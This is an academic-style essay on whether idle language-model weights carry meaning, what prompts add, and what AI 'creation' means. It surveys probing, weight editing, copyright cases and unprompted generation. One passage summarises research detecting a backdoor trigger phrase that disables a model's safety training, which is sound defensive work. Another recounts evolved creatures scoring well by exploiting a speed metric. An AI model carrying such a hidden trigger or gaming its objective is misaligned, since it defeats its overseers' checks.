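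It is less clear whether the result extends to large models. Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that we have no good reason to think individual units and weights in deep networks represent particular aspects of whatever the network models. Duede compares such networks to the simple grids physicists have used to simulate fluids. The large-scale pattern on the grid matches a real flow, but much of the detail doesn't match anything in the fluid. Resemblance can also vary with the task. Townsend (2023) found in *Representation in Neural Networks* that activations in many different colour networks were arranged much like human judgements of colour, while the arrangement in face-recognition networks varied from one network to another.

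Nicholas Shea proposes a different vehicle in "Content and Its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems" (2007). If a network sorts pictures of animals, the hidden activations for different dogs may fall close together, and Shea takes the whole cluster to be the vehicle. The network can classify a dog that wasn't in its training data because the new activations fall inside the cluster. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), Shea gives outside samples a role in identifying the clusters and holds that the content depends partly on how the network developed. No cluster is active in an idle network, but the weights already determine where the activations for any picture would fall.

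### Two facts in four numbers

A very small associative memory makes it easier to see what idle weights could contain. Such a memory stores pairs, and we use one member of a pair (the key) to retrieve the other (the value). Let the key (1, 0) stand for France and (0, 1) for Japan, and let the value (1, 1) stand for Paris and (1, −1) for Tokyo. To store a pair, we multiply each number in the value by each number in the key, which gives a two-by-two table, or matrix. We then add the matrices for the two pairs:

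$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $M$ by the key for France gives (1, 1), and multiplying it by the key for Japan gives (1, −1). In this case, we could also just read the capitals off the columns. But suppose that the key for France is (0.6, 0.8) and the key for Japan is (0.8, −0.6). The same procedure then gives

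$$N=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.2\\-0.2&1.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $N$ by the new keys still gives exactly (1, 1) and (1, −1), although neither pair appears in $N$. All four weights help store both facts, which is the situation Ramsey described. Even so, $N$ as a whole stores these particular facts. If Tokyo were the capital of France and Paris the capital of Japan, the bottom row would have to be 0.2 and −1.4.

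People who think an idle model has content sometimes compare it to a closed book. This suits $M$ better than $N$, because the sentences of a closed book are all on its pages. A compressed file is more like $N$. We can't find the sentences of *Moby-Dick* in a compressed copy, but a standard program can restore them, and most people would say the file contains a novel about a whale even while nobody is reading it. A sceptic can reply that books and compressed files get their meaning from writers and readers. The comparison therefore supports only derived meaning, not original meaning.

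An idle model can also be compared to a sleeping person, who still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, as opposed to a thought the person is having now. A sleeping brain is active, however, so a closer comparison is a patient in certain heart operations, where surgeons cool the body until electrical activity in the brain stops. Patients usually wake up with their memories, and it would be odd to say that they had no beliefs during the operation and got them all back afterwards. If they did have beliefs, content can survive in a structure in which nothing is happening. But this applies to an idle model only if the model has beliefs, or something like them, when it runs.

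We could also say that the weights have a disposition, as a glass is fragile even when nobody drops it. $N$ would give (1, 1) if we multiplied it by the key for France. But a glass's fragility isn't about breaking, so having a disposition isn't enough to have content. Searle held that an unconscious belief is a feature of the brain that can cause a conscious thought. Similarly, someone could hold that weights have content only because they can produce activations that have it. Goldstein and Levinstein could then accept that an idle model knows the capital of France in this limited sense. O'Brien and Opie make a stronger claim, that the weights themselves represent something and that this explains the activations.

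Unlike a sleeper, an idle file also can't do anything without a computer and a program that uses its numbers in the right way. Suppose the program swaps the rows and columns of $N$ before multiplying. Putting in (1, 1), for Paris, then gives (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the key for France. We can therefore use the same four numbers to find which country Paris is the capital of, but a program that only multiplies by $N$ never uses this information.

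Large models have a similar limitation. In "The Reversal Curse" (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The content stored in a set of weights seems to depend partly on the program that runs them.

### Could a rock store the same facts?

If so much depends on the program, perhaps any object could store anything, given the right program. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must match the program's structure.

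Suppose a computation goes through the states A, B and A, and a rock warming in the sun has a different temperature at each of three moments. We can label the first and last temperatures A and the middle one B, so that the rock has gone through the same states as the computation. If that is enough for the rock to have performed the computation, then what a computer computes is up to whoever interprets it, and so is what a file of weights contains.

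David Chalmers replies that an interpretation must also be right about what would have happened in other circumstances. A real program determines what comes next if the machine starts in B or if somebody presses a key, but our interpretation of the rock covers only what happened to it. In "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996), Chalmers admits this condition is not quite enough, because an object with a clock and a dial could meet it for some simple computations. He also requires the parts of a computation's state to correspond to separate parts of the object, with the right causal connections between them. A computer can meet this requirement, but for any complicated program an ordinary rock almost certainly can't.

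O'Brien and Opie object that even digestion would count as computing something on Chalmers's account. Chalmers accepts this, but says that having a mind, unlike digestion, depends on which computation a system carries out. O'Brien and Opie think this notion of computation is too broad to explain why intelligent systems are special, and they also require that content shape the process.

An idle file has no causal transitions, so by Chalmers's standard it isn't computing anything. But his reply suggests how to tell whether the file stores something or the interpreter has supplied it. We could turn any four numbers into "Paris" and "Tokyo" with a suitable list, but the list would already contain the capitals. A program that multiplies matrices contains no facts about geography, yet it retrieves the right capitals when given $N$ and almost never does when given four random numbers. The facts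 must therefore come from the weights, together with the code that specifies which numbers stand for which places.

### What probes find in a running model

Researchers face the same problem when they train a probe to read something from a model's activations, since the probe might be computing it from other information there. Goldstein and Levinstein explain the worry with Othello-GPT, the small model trained on lists of moves. Its activations might record only the moves so far. A probe that had learned the rules of Othello could then compute the board position from those moves, even if the model itself didn't represent it.

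Kenneth Li and colleagues, who built Othello-GPT, had evidence against this. Their probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares in the trained model, but about a quarter in a model with random weights. When they changed the activations to match a different board, the average number of errors in the moves predicted for that board fell from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well for boards that could never come up in a real game, so the model could not have been recalling games from its training data.

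For "Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs" (2024), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a model on short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the model never saw the states in between. As training went on, a probe could read those intermediate states from the model's activations increasingly well. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote were correct.

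Jin and Rinard tested whether the probe itself was interpreting the programs by giving the commands different meanings and training a new probe to read what the grid would look like under those meanings. The model and its activations stayed the same. If the activations recorded only the text of the programs, a probe should have learned either set of meanings about equally well, but the new probe did much worse. The activations therefore matched the commands' actual effects more closely than the alternative ones. This doesn't conflict with the argument that text alone leaves reference open, because the training data included examples of what the commands did.

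As the experiments on rhyme showed, a probe can find information that a model doesn't use. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend looking at what the rest of the system does with a state, because correlation alone doesn't establish what the state represents. Williams and colleagues likewise stress that information counts as belief only if the model uses it. The Othello interventions show that the model uses the information, while Jin and Rinard's check shows only that the information is in the activations.

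These experiments are only indirect evidence about an idle model, since the researchers had to run the model to get any activations. But the trained and random versions of Othello-GPT had the same design and received the same lists of moves, so the difference in what the probes could read must come from the weights. While the model is idle, its weights contain what it needs to work out a board from a list of moves, but they don't represent any particular board, much as a sleeping chess player knows how knights move without having a game in mind.

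### Editing and reading the weights

A more direct test is to change the weights and see how the model's output changes. In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues treated a matrix in the middle layers of a language model as an associative memory. To edit a memory, we take the difference between the new value and the old one, multiply it by the key, and add the result to the matrix. For example, to change the value for France in $M$ from (1, 1) to (3, 1), we change only the top-left weight, from 1 to 3. The value for Japan remains (1, −1). In a real model the keys overlap, so the method is designed to disturb other facts as little as possible.

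In one case, Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then did so in new contexts too. They tested thousands of such edits on the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more likely than the old one almost every time with the original wording, and 96% of the time with rephrased wording. Answers about similar subjects changed only slightly.

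Later studies cast doubt on what such edits show. Meng and colleagues had chosen which layers to edit by finding the activations that mattered most to the model's answer. Peter Hase and colleagues found in "Does Localization Inform Editing?" (2023) that this method of locating a fact barely helps predict which layer is best to edit. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer. In "Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing" (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues tested edits on 5,000 facts and found that models often failed to update related facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still recommend it to visitors to Paris, which a person who believed the tower was in Rome would not do.

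Editing may thus change how a model answers certain questions without giving it anything as well connected as a human belief. Still, a small change to the weights can alter what a model says about one subject without affecting most others, so the weights are organised at least partly by subject, even if we can't say exactly where each fact is.

Some methods from 2025 start from the weights instead of the activations. In "Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability", Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms and colleagues replaced a standard component of neural networks with a simpler one that multiplies two weighted sums of the input. We can then write down exactly how much each pair of inputs contributes to each output. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the most important patterns in these numbers looked like parts of digits. The researchers used these patterns, found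 from the weights alone, to design changes to images that would fool the network.

In "Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits", Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, which left few enough connections to trace by hand. One group of connections closes quoted text in a computer program with the matching quotation mark. One unit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. Attention then carries this information to the end of the quoted text, where the model predicts the closing mark. When the researchers disabled the rest of the model, these connections could still do the task.

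This is harder with ordinary models. In "Watch the Weights", Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan compared models' weights before and after additional training. The main directions in which the weights had changed corresponded to new behaviours, such as responding to a secret phrase that turned off a model's safety training. By monitoring activity along these directions, they stopped up to 100% of attacks that used such a phrase, with a false alarm rate below 1.2%. They found the directions without running the models, but they had to see which inputs activated a direction to work out what it was for.

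With these methods, researchers can sometimes discover from the weights what a network will do before anyone runs it, which is evidence against the view that idle weights are an undifferentiated mass of numbers. But the labels researchers assign depend on information from outside the weights. For example, they need a separate vocabulary list, which maps tokens to text, to know that a unit detects quotation marks. Even a complete description of the mechanism would not settle which city "Rome" refers to, since a model trained on the imaginary language English\* would have the same mechanism.

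### Do weights contain songs and photographs?

In November 2025, two courts gave opposite answers to a narrower question, whether a model's weights contain works from its training data. In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. She found that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). A week later, in GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that the weights therefore contained copies of them. The facts differed as well as the law. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics, whereas the English judge found that Stable Diffusion stored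 none of the photographs. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*), and a Court of Appeal hearing was due in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). The Munich judgment was also open to appeal. The Munich court has since ruled against the music generator Suno, comparing its model to JPEG and MP3 files, which don't preserve a work exactly either (The Freelance, 2026, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*).

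A compressed file can contain a text without being about anything, because the text may be gibberish. But if a model's weights contain a song's lyrics, they carry the lyrics' derived meaning as much as an MP3 of the song does, even while the model is idle. This argument covers only what a model has memorised. Othello-GPT had no original text from which to copy the ability to work out a board, so any content in its weights must come from how training shaped them and what they do when the model runs.

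## What the prompt adds, and what models produce without one

Whatever a model's weights contain, it needs some input before it can produce text, usually a request that somebody has typed. The request does several things at once, and a model may be able to do without some of them, so the output's meaning may not come entirely from the request.

### Three roles of a prompt

A prompt starts the computation by giving the network an input. Any token can serve as that input, as the start marker did for the toy model that wrote "sun shines".

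A prompt also selects among the texts that a model could produce. With only a start marker, the toy model writes "sun shines" with a probability of 0.36. If we type "sun" ourselves, the two texts about rain drop out, and the probability that "shines" comes next is 0.9. In general, if $z$ is the prompt and $x$ is what follows it, then

$$p(x\mid z)=\frac{p(z,x)}{p(z)}$$

where $p(z,x)$ is the probability that the model writes both the prompt and the continuation by itself. In the example, this gives 0.36/0.4 = 0.9. A model that samples from all its probabilities could therefore write any request itself and then answer it. But it would hardly ever write a particular one. If a request has twenty tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of one in ten, only about one text in 10²⁰ will begin with that request. Without selection, a model would be useless for most purposes, but it could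 still write.

Finally, a prompt can supply an intention, because the person who types it wants something, but the network receives only the words. If someone in France and someone in Texas both type "When is the Paris fair?", each meaning the Paris nearer home, the model computes the same probabilities for both. Their intentions might still affect what "Paris" refers to in the answer, if reference depends on facts outside the model.

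### Does meaning arise in the exchange?

Some recent accounts locate meaning in the exchange between a person and a model. They differ in the role they assign to the prompt.

Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen (2025), in *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, apply the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs to prompting. In Peirce's theory, a sign stands for an object and has an effect on an interpreter, called the interpretant. In their version, the sign is the text of the prompt, the object includes the subject matter and the user's intention, and the interpretant is the model's processing and reply. The reply then becomes a new sign for the user to interpret. A user who asks for a description of a foggy forest at dawn may find the reply too plain and ask for something more poetic, and the exchange continues until the user is satisfied.

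This account gives the model a larger role than the popular claim does, because it counts the model as an interpreter even though the model has no conscious understanding. But it requires the prompt to supply an intention, so if a random process wrote the request about the forest, part of the object would be missing. This requirement comes from how Thellefsen and colleagues apply Peirce's theory. The theory itself also covers signs that nobody intends, such as smoke as a sign of fire. Their account is also mainly about successful communication, but a text can have meaning without being communicated, as a letter lost in the post does.

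Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, relies more on selection. Johnson calls the patterns of meaning that arise between people and models "semantic auroras", because the northern lights come from the interaction of the Earth and the Sun and belong to neither. On this view, the prompt helps to produce a model's answers, which are not already waiting inside it. As evidence, Johnson reports that in 2022 small changes of wording could produce quite different answers. One such change was asking how unimportant religion was in the respondent's life instead of how important, although people treat the two questions as nearly equivalent.

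This shows that the output depends on the prompt, but not that meaning is absent until someone asks, because the weights already fix the probability of every answer to every wording. Johnson compares prompting to measurement in quantum physics, where the result may not exist before the measurement. Johnson says this is only an analogy, and it fails here because the weights, the prompt and the random numbers fix the output in advance. Because the answers were unstable, Johnson also asked each question in about a dozen ways and combined the results to estimate the model's "embedded value position". That would make little sense unless the model had some fairly stable tendency to estimate.

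Enactivists think that living beings create meaning by acting in their surroundings and with each other. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, apply this view more strictly than Johnson does. They argue that two participants can make sense of something together only if both are autonomous, and that a model isn't, because it depends on people to exist and has no norms of its own. People therefore do extra work to make the conversation meaningful, much as some users of automated insulin systems speak on behalf of their devices.

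Cuffari and colleagues point out that conversations between people and models don't take place without human prompting. This is true because a conversation with a person requires a person, but it doesn't show that a model needs a human prompt to produce meaningful text. They also accept that a model's text has a derived kind of intentionality because the model learned from human writing. That reason applies whoever wrote the prompt.

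*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) gives the prompt the smallest role. It argues that model output is intelligible because the model reactivates, without understanding them, regularities that people have built up over centuries of using signs. This explanation depends on a history of human writing and reading, but not on the person at the keyboard intending anything in particular.

People also seem to be putting less of their intention into words. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. For example, a user might paste in an error message without asking for a fix. The user still wants something, but the model has to rely more on what it has learned about what people usually want.

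### Starting from a comma or a question mark

We can test how much of the selection a model can do by giving it a prompt with almost no content. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models 36 openings that named no topic. Some were phrases such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." and others were single punctuation marks. Each model produced 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, 256,000 in all.

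They also left out the chat template, the set of markers that identifies who is speaking in a conversation with a chatbot. Given the text "Let's think step by step.", a model with a template tends to reply with a question about what the user would like to think about, while a model without one continues the text. The template can also narrow what a model writes. When Kwon and Zou prompted models for a metaphor about time, most answers with a template compared time to a river or a weaver, while answers without one also compared it to a mirror, an architect or a currency.

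The texts covered many subjects, including law, cooking and archaeology, and the mix varied by model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Together, these two subjects made up 22.7% of Qwen's texts and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Meta's Llama models wrote more about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Religious text made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's output and almost none of GPT-OSS's. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect were common in its training data.

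The models also differed in how advanced their texts were. About 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts were at an advanced or expert level, compared with 27.6% of Llama's. But what a model writes about unprompted doesn't reliably show what it can do. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, although it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal tests.

Some texts broke down into repetition. Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the text. Overall, 6.8% of texts were degenerate, with rates from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Once repetition started, it nearly always continued until the text reached its maximum length. One degenerate text from a Llama model contained working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts, which presumably came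 from the training data.

The experiment has several limits:

- The openings still did some selecting. Phrases such as "This study analyzes" led to more text about medicine and biology, while punctuation marks led to more mathematics and programming.
- All 16 models had gone through further training after learning to predict text, so the results don't show what the first stage of training would produce alone.
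- A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned the topics. On a sample of the texts, it and two other models all chose the same label only 63% of the time, although they agreed on the main differences between families.
- Kwon and Zou judged most of the texts to be coherent but measured only repetition, and a text can make no sense without repeating itself.

Even so, a question mark contains no information about graph algorithms or the Gospel of Matthew. When a model continues it with a passage about either, the subject must come from the weights and the random numbers.

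### Choosing a topic before the first word

Random numbers may play only a small part in the choice. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared a pre-trained model, which had learned only to predict text, with a version that developers had trained further to act as an assistant. The study used eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. For every request, the assistant's answers covered fewer topics, and its most common topic came up more often.

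This alone doesn't show when the model settles on a topic, since it could pick the same food each time but do so only when it reaches the word that names it. To find out, the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer themselves, for example "Haggis is". The assistant was then less certain about the words that followed than when it had been asked to describe haggis. The pre-trained model was more certain, perhaps because the opening narrowed a question the model had left open.

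When researchers asked the assistant whether somebody else had written the start of its answer, it often answered correctly. It did so even when the inserted opening suited the request, such as one about haggis after a request for a food, so it was not just detecting answers that didn't fit the question. The researchers then replaced the activations stored for the words of the request with those from a request about the opening's subject, such as haggis. In all five subject areas tested, the model became much less likely to report that somebody else had written the opening. It therefore seems to store something about its intended topic while processing the request, and to compare the answer with it later. But the requests were simple, and the replacement test used only one model, Llama 3.1 70B.

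If this is right, the person who asks for "a food" chooses the category, and the model's training largely determines which food it produces. People also influenced that result through the examples and judgements used in training, but most of them never saw the request.

### Questions that nobody asked

In *Magpie* (2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues removed the user's question altogether. In a chat template, one marker opens the user's turn and another opens the model's reply. They gave Meta's Llama 3 chat models only the marker for the user's turn. Since a model continues whatever text it receives, these models wrote the kind of message a user might send. The researchers then added the marker for the reply, and each model answered the question it had written.

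The researchers generated 4 million requests this way, each with a reply. In the part they analysed, more than half of the requests were for information, and others were for creative writing, advice, plans or help with mathematics. They used a Llama model to rate the requests, but its ratings are weak evidence of quality. Stronger evidence is that a pre-trained Llama 3 model, after training on the data, did about as well on some tasks as Meta's own chat version, which was trained on more than 10 million examples.

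This is close to a real version of the thought experiment in which a random process writes a prompt. Xu and colleagues wanted useful questions in general, but nobody wanted to know the answer to any particular one. If an answer got its meaning from the questioner's intention, the answers in this collection would be meaningless, even though the same answers would have meaning if a curious user had asked the same questions.

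The marker for the user's turn is still a human invention, and it works because the model learned during training what usually follows it. But the marker doesn't specify what question the model should generate.

### Agents with no task

A model that can store notes and read them later can keep going for much longer than a single answer. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) built agents from six leading models of the time and ran each three times, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note that became its input for the next. It could also save information to memory and send messages to a human operator.

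Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and worked on it methodically. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour, such as predicting what it would do next and checking whether it was right. In the other seven, it wrote philosophically about its own nature. All the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 followed the first pattern, and all those with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 followed the third. xAI's Grok 4 followed a different pattern in each run.

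One o3 agent began by studying ant colonies, which have inspired algorithms for finding good routes. In these algorithms, simulated ants leave a numerical "pheromone" on good routes, which makes later ants more likely to take them. The agent proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark routes that turned out badly. Its formula divided a route's attractiveness by $1+\tau^{\gamma}$, where $\tau$ is the amount of negative pheromone and $\gamma$ determines how quickly its effect grows. If $\gamma$ is 1, a route with 3 units of negative pheromone becomes a quarter as attractive.

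Over the following cycles, the agent analysed a simple case with two routes and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it went through the code step by step and found four mistakes. Nobody had asked for an algorithm or mentioned ants, but the idea was not wholly new. James Montgomery and Marcus Randall had described an "anti-pheromone" for such algorithms in 2002. Szeider reports no test of whether the agent's version works.

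The agents still had human words to work from, however. Their system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever sets up the model, told them, "You have no external task and can do what you want." It also called them autonomous, told them to choose something to explore, and explained that they existed in cycles. This gave each agent a subject, itself, which makes it less surprising that many of the runs turned to that subject.

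The operator sometimes contributed too. One Opus agent concluded that limits give life meaning after the operator remarked that their game was "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal". The o3 agents sent less than one message per run on average, so the operator's contribution matters less for the ant project. Consistency across runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Szeider used settings that made sampling nearly deterministic for most of the models. Szeider attributes the behaviour to training on human text and does not claim that the agents were self-aware.

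### Training on tasks that models set themselves

Models can also choose their own tasks during training. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes all the training problems and solves them, and it learns from feedback on both. Similar methods keep more human guidance. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) restricts the question-writing model to a given topic, such as arithmetic, and *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) requires a reward function to score the answers.

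"Data-free" here means only that this stage of training needs no further examples. People don't have to set the problems, but the models can understand the task and write problems because they have already learned from human writing.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went further and started with two networks whose weights were random. One network, the generator, writes short computer programs. The computer runs them, and the other network, the learner, tries to predict the output, a sequence of numbers from 0 to 255. The generator gets a reward when its program would change the learner's weights substantially and in line with what the learner has recently been learning. Rewarding it just for difficult sequences would not work, because random numbers are difficult to predict but teach the learner nothing.

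The learner never trained on natural data, but it became better at predicting English text, images, speech and melodies as the researchers used more computing power. Their explanation is that very different kinds of data share patterns such as repetition and nesting, so practice on one kind can help with another. The learner improved much more slowly when it trained on programs drawn at random, without a generator that adapted to it.

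People still designed the system, and they used prediction errors on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. More importantly, Cowsik and colleagues measured how well the learner predicted existing text, but didn't test whether it could write any. It could learn from a passage of English that "Rome" was likely to occur again, but nothing in its training could have connected the word with a city. If such a network has meaningful states, their meaning can't have come from human writers.

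### What people still contribute

The experiments remove different human contributions, as the table shows.

| Set-up | What people no longer supply | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon and Zou | A topic, a task and a chat template | A short opening, the training text and later training |
| Asvin G. and Lindsey | The choice of a particular topic | A request that names a category, the training text and later training |
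| Xu and colleagues | The user's question | The template, the training text and later training |
| Szeider | A set task | The system prompt, some replies, the training text and later training |
| *Absolute Zero* | The practice problems | The training text and the rules for feedback |
| Cowsik and colleagues | The training text | The design, and natural data for choosing the settings |

A model can therefore produce coherent text on a definite subject without anyone asking for it. A prompt must start the computation, but a single marker is enough. If the prompt doesn't set a topic, the weights and the random numbers determine it. The *Magpie* data also show that a question can be coherent even if nobody intended to ask it.

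Every set-up that produced readable prose used weights shaped by human writing, and the one that removed this writing tested only prediction, so these results are not evidence that models can do without people altogether. If the prose has derived meaning, that meaning comes mainly from the many people who wrote the training text, all of it before the model received its first token.

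## What "de novo creation" can mean

A novelist learns nearly every word from other people and can still write a new book. So even if a model's words get all their meaning from human writers, the model might use them to make something new. Whether that happens depends on what we mean by "new".

"De novo" is Latin for "anew". Geneticists call a mutation de novo if a child has it and neither parent does, even though it consists of the same four chemical letters as all other DNA. So the phrase doesn't mean "from nothing" in genetics. It can mean several things in arguments about AI.

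| Sense | Something that qualifies | Something that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Made from nothing | The world, in Christian doctrine | Any painting, since the painter needs paint |
| Not a copy | A new photograph of the Eiffel Tower | A photocopy of an old one |
| Not a recombination | Disputed | A mermaid |
| New to its maker | Leibniz's calculus, though Newton already had it | A proof learned by heart |
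| New in history | The first wristwatch | The second |
| A new kind of thing | The first car | Another bottle from a production line |
| Made on purpose | A planned garden | Spilled paint that happens to look good |

People don't make things from nothing either, so the first sense, creation from nothing, can't distinguish them from models. It is also hard to judge whether something is more than a recombination without specifying the size of the parts. *Hamlet* recombines letters, and mostly existing words, but it doesn't recombine existing speeches. The claim that models only rearrange what people made can therefore be true of letters and false of sentences, and researchers can measure how long the copied pieces are.

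### Boden's distinctions

The philosopher Margaret Boden calls a surprising and valuable idea psychologically creative if it is new to whoever has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives an example of the first kind, a student who thinks of the view that free will is compatible with determinism without knowing that philosophers have defended it for millennia.

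A similar machine case might be the o3 agent that proposed a "negative pheromone" for ant algorithms more than twenty years after Montgomery and Randall did. But the idea was new to the agent only if it didn't come from a description in the training text, and Szeider's experiment can't establish whether it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a program's work as psychologically new if it differs from the program's earlier work. This test is too easy for a model that may have memorised somebody else's work. Maria Kronfeldner's condition suits models better. She thinks Newton and Leibniz were both original because neither copied the calculus from the other.

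AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a plausible example of historical novelty from a machine. It learned from 160,000 human games and then from about 100 million games against versions of itself, and commentators found that it played very differently from human experts.

Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. One, combinational creativity, joins old ideas, as whoever first imagined Pegasus joined a horse and wings. Herbelot's *Infinity is not everything* describes a machine example, a generated picture of a Star Wars stormtrooper hoovering a beach, and gives the credit to the person who wrote the prompt. That seems right about the idea, but the prompt presumably left the stormtrooper's exact pose and the shape of the waves to the model. A model can also choose which ideas to combine if nobody specifies them.

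Exploratory creativity means finding new possibilities within the rules of an existing style. Dickens used the ordinary rules of English grammar when he piled up adjectives to describe Scrooge. Similarly, David Cope's program EMI composed music in the styles of known composers.

Transformational creativity changes the rules. Schoenberg wrote music that no longer had to return to its opening key, and Lobachevsky dropped one of Euclid's axioms. Machine examples are harder to find. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using a genetic algorithm to look for a circuit that would oscillate. The algorithm makes random changes to designs and keeps the ones that score best. One result was a radio that picked up oscillations from a nearby computer. The researchers had not thought of radio signals as part of the problem, but nothing in the algorithm excluded them. So the circuit arguably broke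 the researchers' assumptions while staying within the algorithm's rules.

### Lovelace's objection

The best-known denial that machines can create anything dates from 1843. Ada Lovelace translated Luigi Menabrea's *Sketch of The Analytical Engine*, an article about a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, and added long notes of her own. In them she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". But she expected it to lead to new insights indirectly, because mathematicians would have to rearrange their subject to suit the machine.

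In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing answered the claim that machines never do anything really new by arguing that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't just grow from what their teachers taught them. He also disputed the claim that machines can't surprise us, saying that they often surprised him. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

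In 1994, Karl Sims used a genetic algorithm to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. The algorithm scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten seconds. Some of the best scores went to tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Sims had chosen to reward speed, but he hadn't foreseen that falling would earn a high score.

Surprise is a weak standard, however, since a slot machine can surprise us too. In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a stricter one, the Lovelace Test. The machine must produce something by a process it can repeat, not by a hardware fault. It passes if neither its designers nor anyone else with their knowledge and resources can explain how it did so from its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. Sims's creatures don't pass, because we can easily explain their high scores once we see them fall.

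Whether a language model passes depends on what counts as an explanation. Its developers can list every multiplication that led to a poem, but they usually can't say why the poem contains a particular image. If the list counts as an explanation, no ordinary program can pass. If an explanation must also account for the image, models might pass today and fail in a few years, when researchers understand them better. It would be odd if a poem became less creative because somebody had worked out how the model chose its rhymes, since a complete account of how Beethoven's brain worked wouldn't show that he had composed nothing new.

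### Is the output already in the inputs?

According to the creation argument, a model makes nothing new because the training data, the prompt and the random numbers determine its output. The premise is close to true, but the conclusion follows only if the inputs already contain everything they determine.

A theorem is in the axioms in the sense that it follows from them, but people can read the axioms and never think of the theorem. Euclid's axioms fit on a page, and mathematicians were still finding new consequences of them two thousand years later. If nothing that follows from what we already have can be new, then no theorem proved from accepted axioms has ever been new.

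A defender of the argument could say that mathematicians discover theorems rather than create them. That may be right, but it applies equally to a person and a machine that find the same proof. It also doesn't cover poems, which we don't normally think of as discoveries.

That a model could in principle produce a text does not mean the text is already in it. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig (2025), in *Disembodied creativity in generative AI*, report that Gary Marcus compares language models to Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book of a certain length. A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so unless a sampling rule excludes unlikely tokens, it could in principle write any text that fits its vocabulary and length limit. The same is true of a model with random weights, and of a typewriter. Training changes which texts the model is likely to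 write.

The argument may also apply to people. If determinism is true, a composer's genes, upbringing and surroundings fix every note she writes. If it is false, we may only have to add chance events to the list, much like a model's random numbers. People receive far more varied input than a language model, including from their own bodies, but their output is still a function of their inputs. Someone who believes in free will that is neither caused nor random can reject the comparison, but then the argument against machines depends on that belief.

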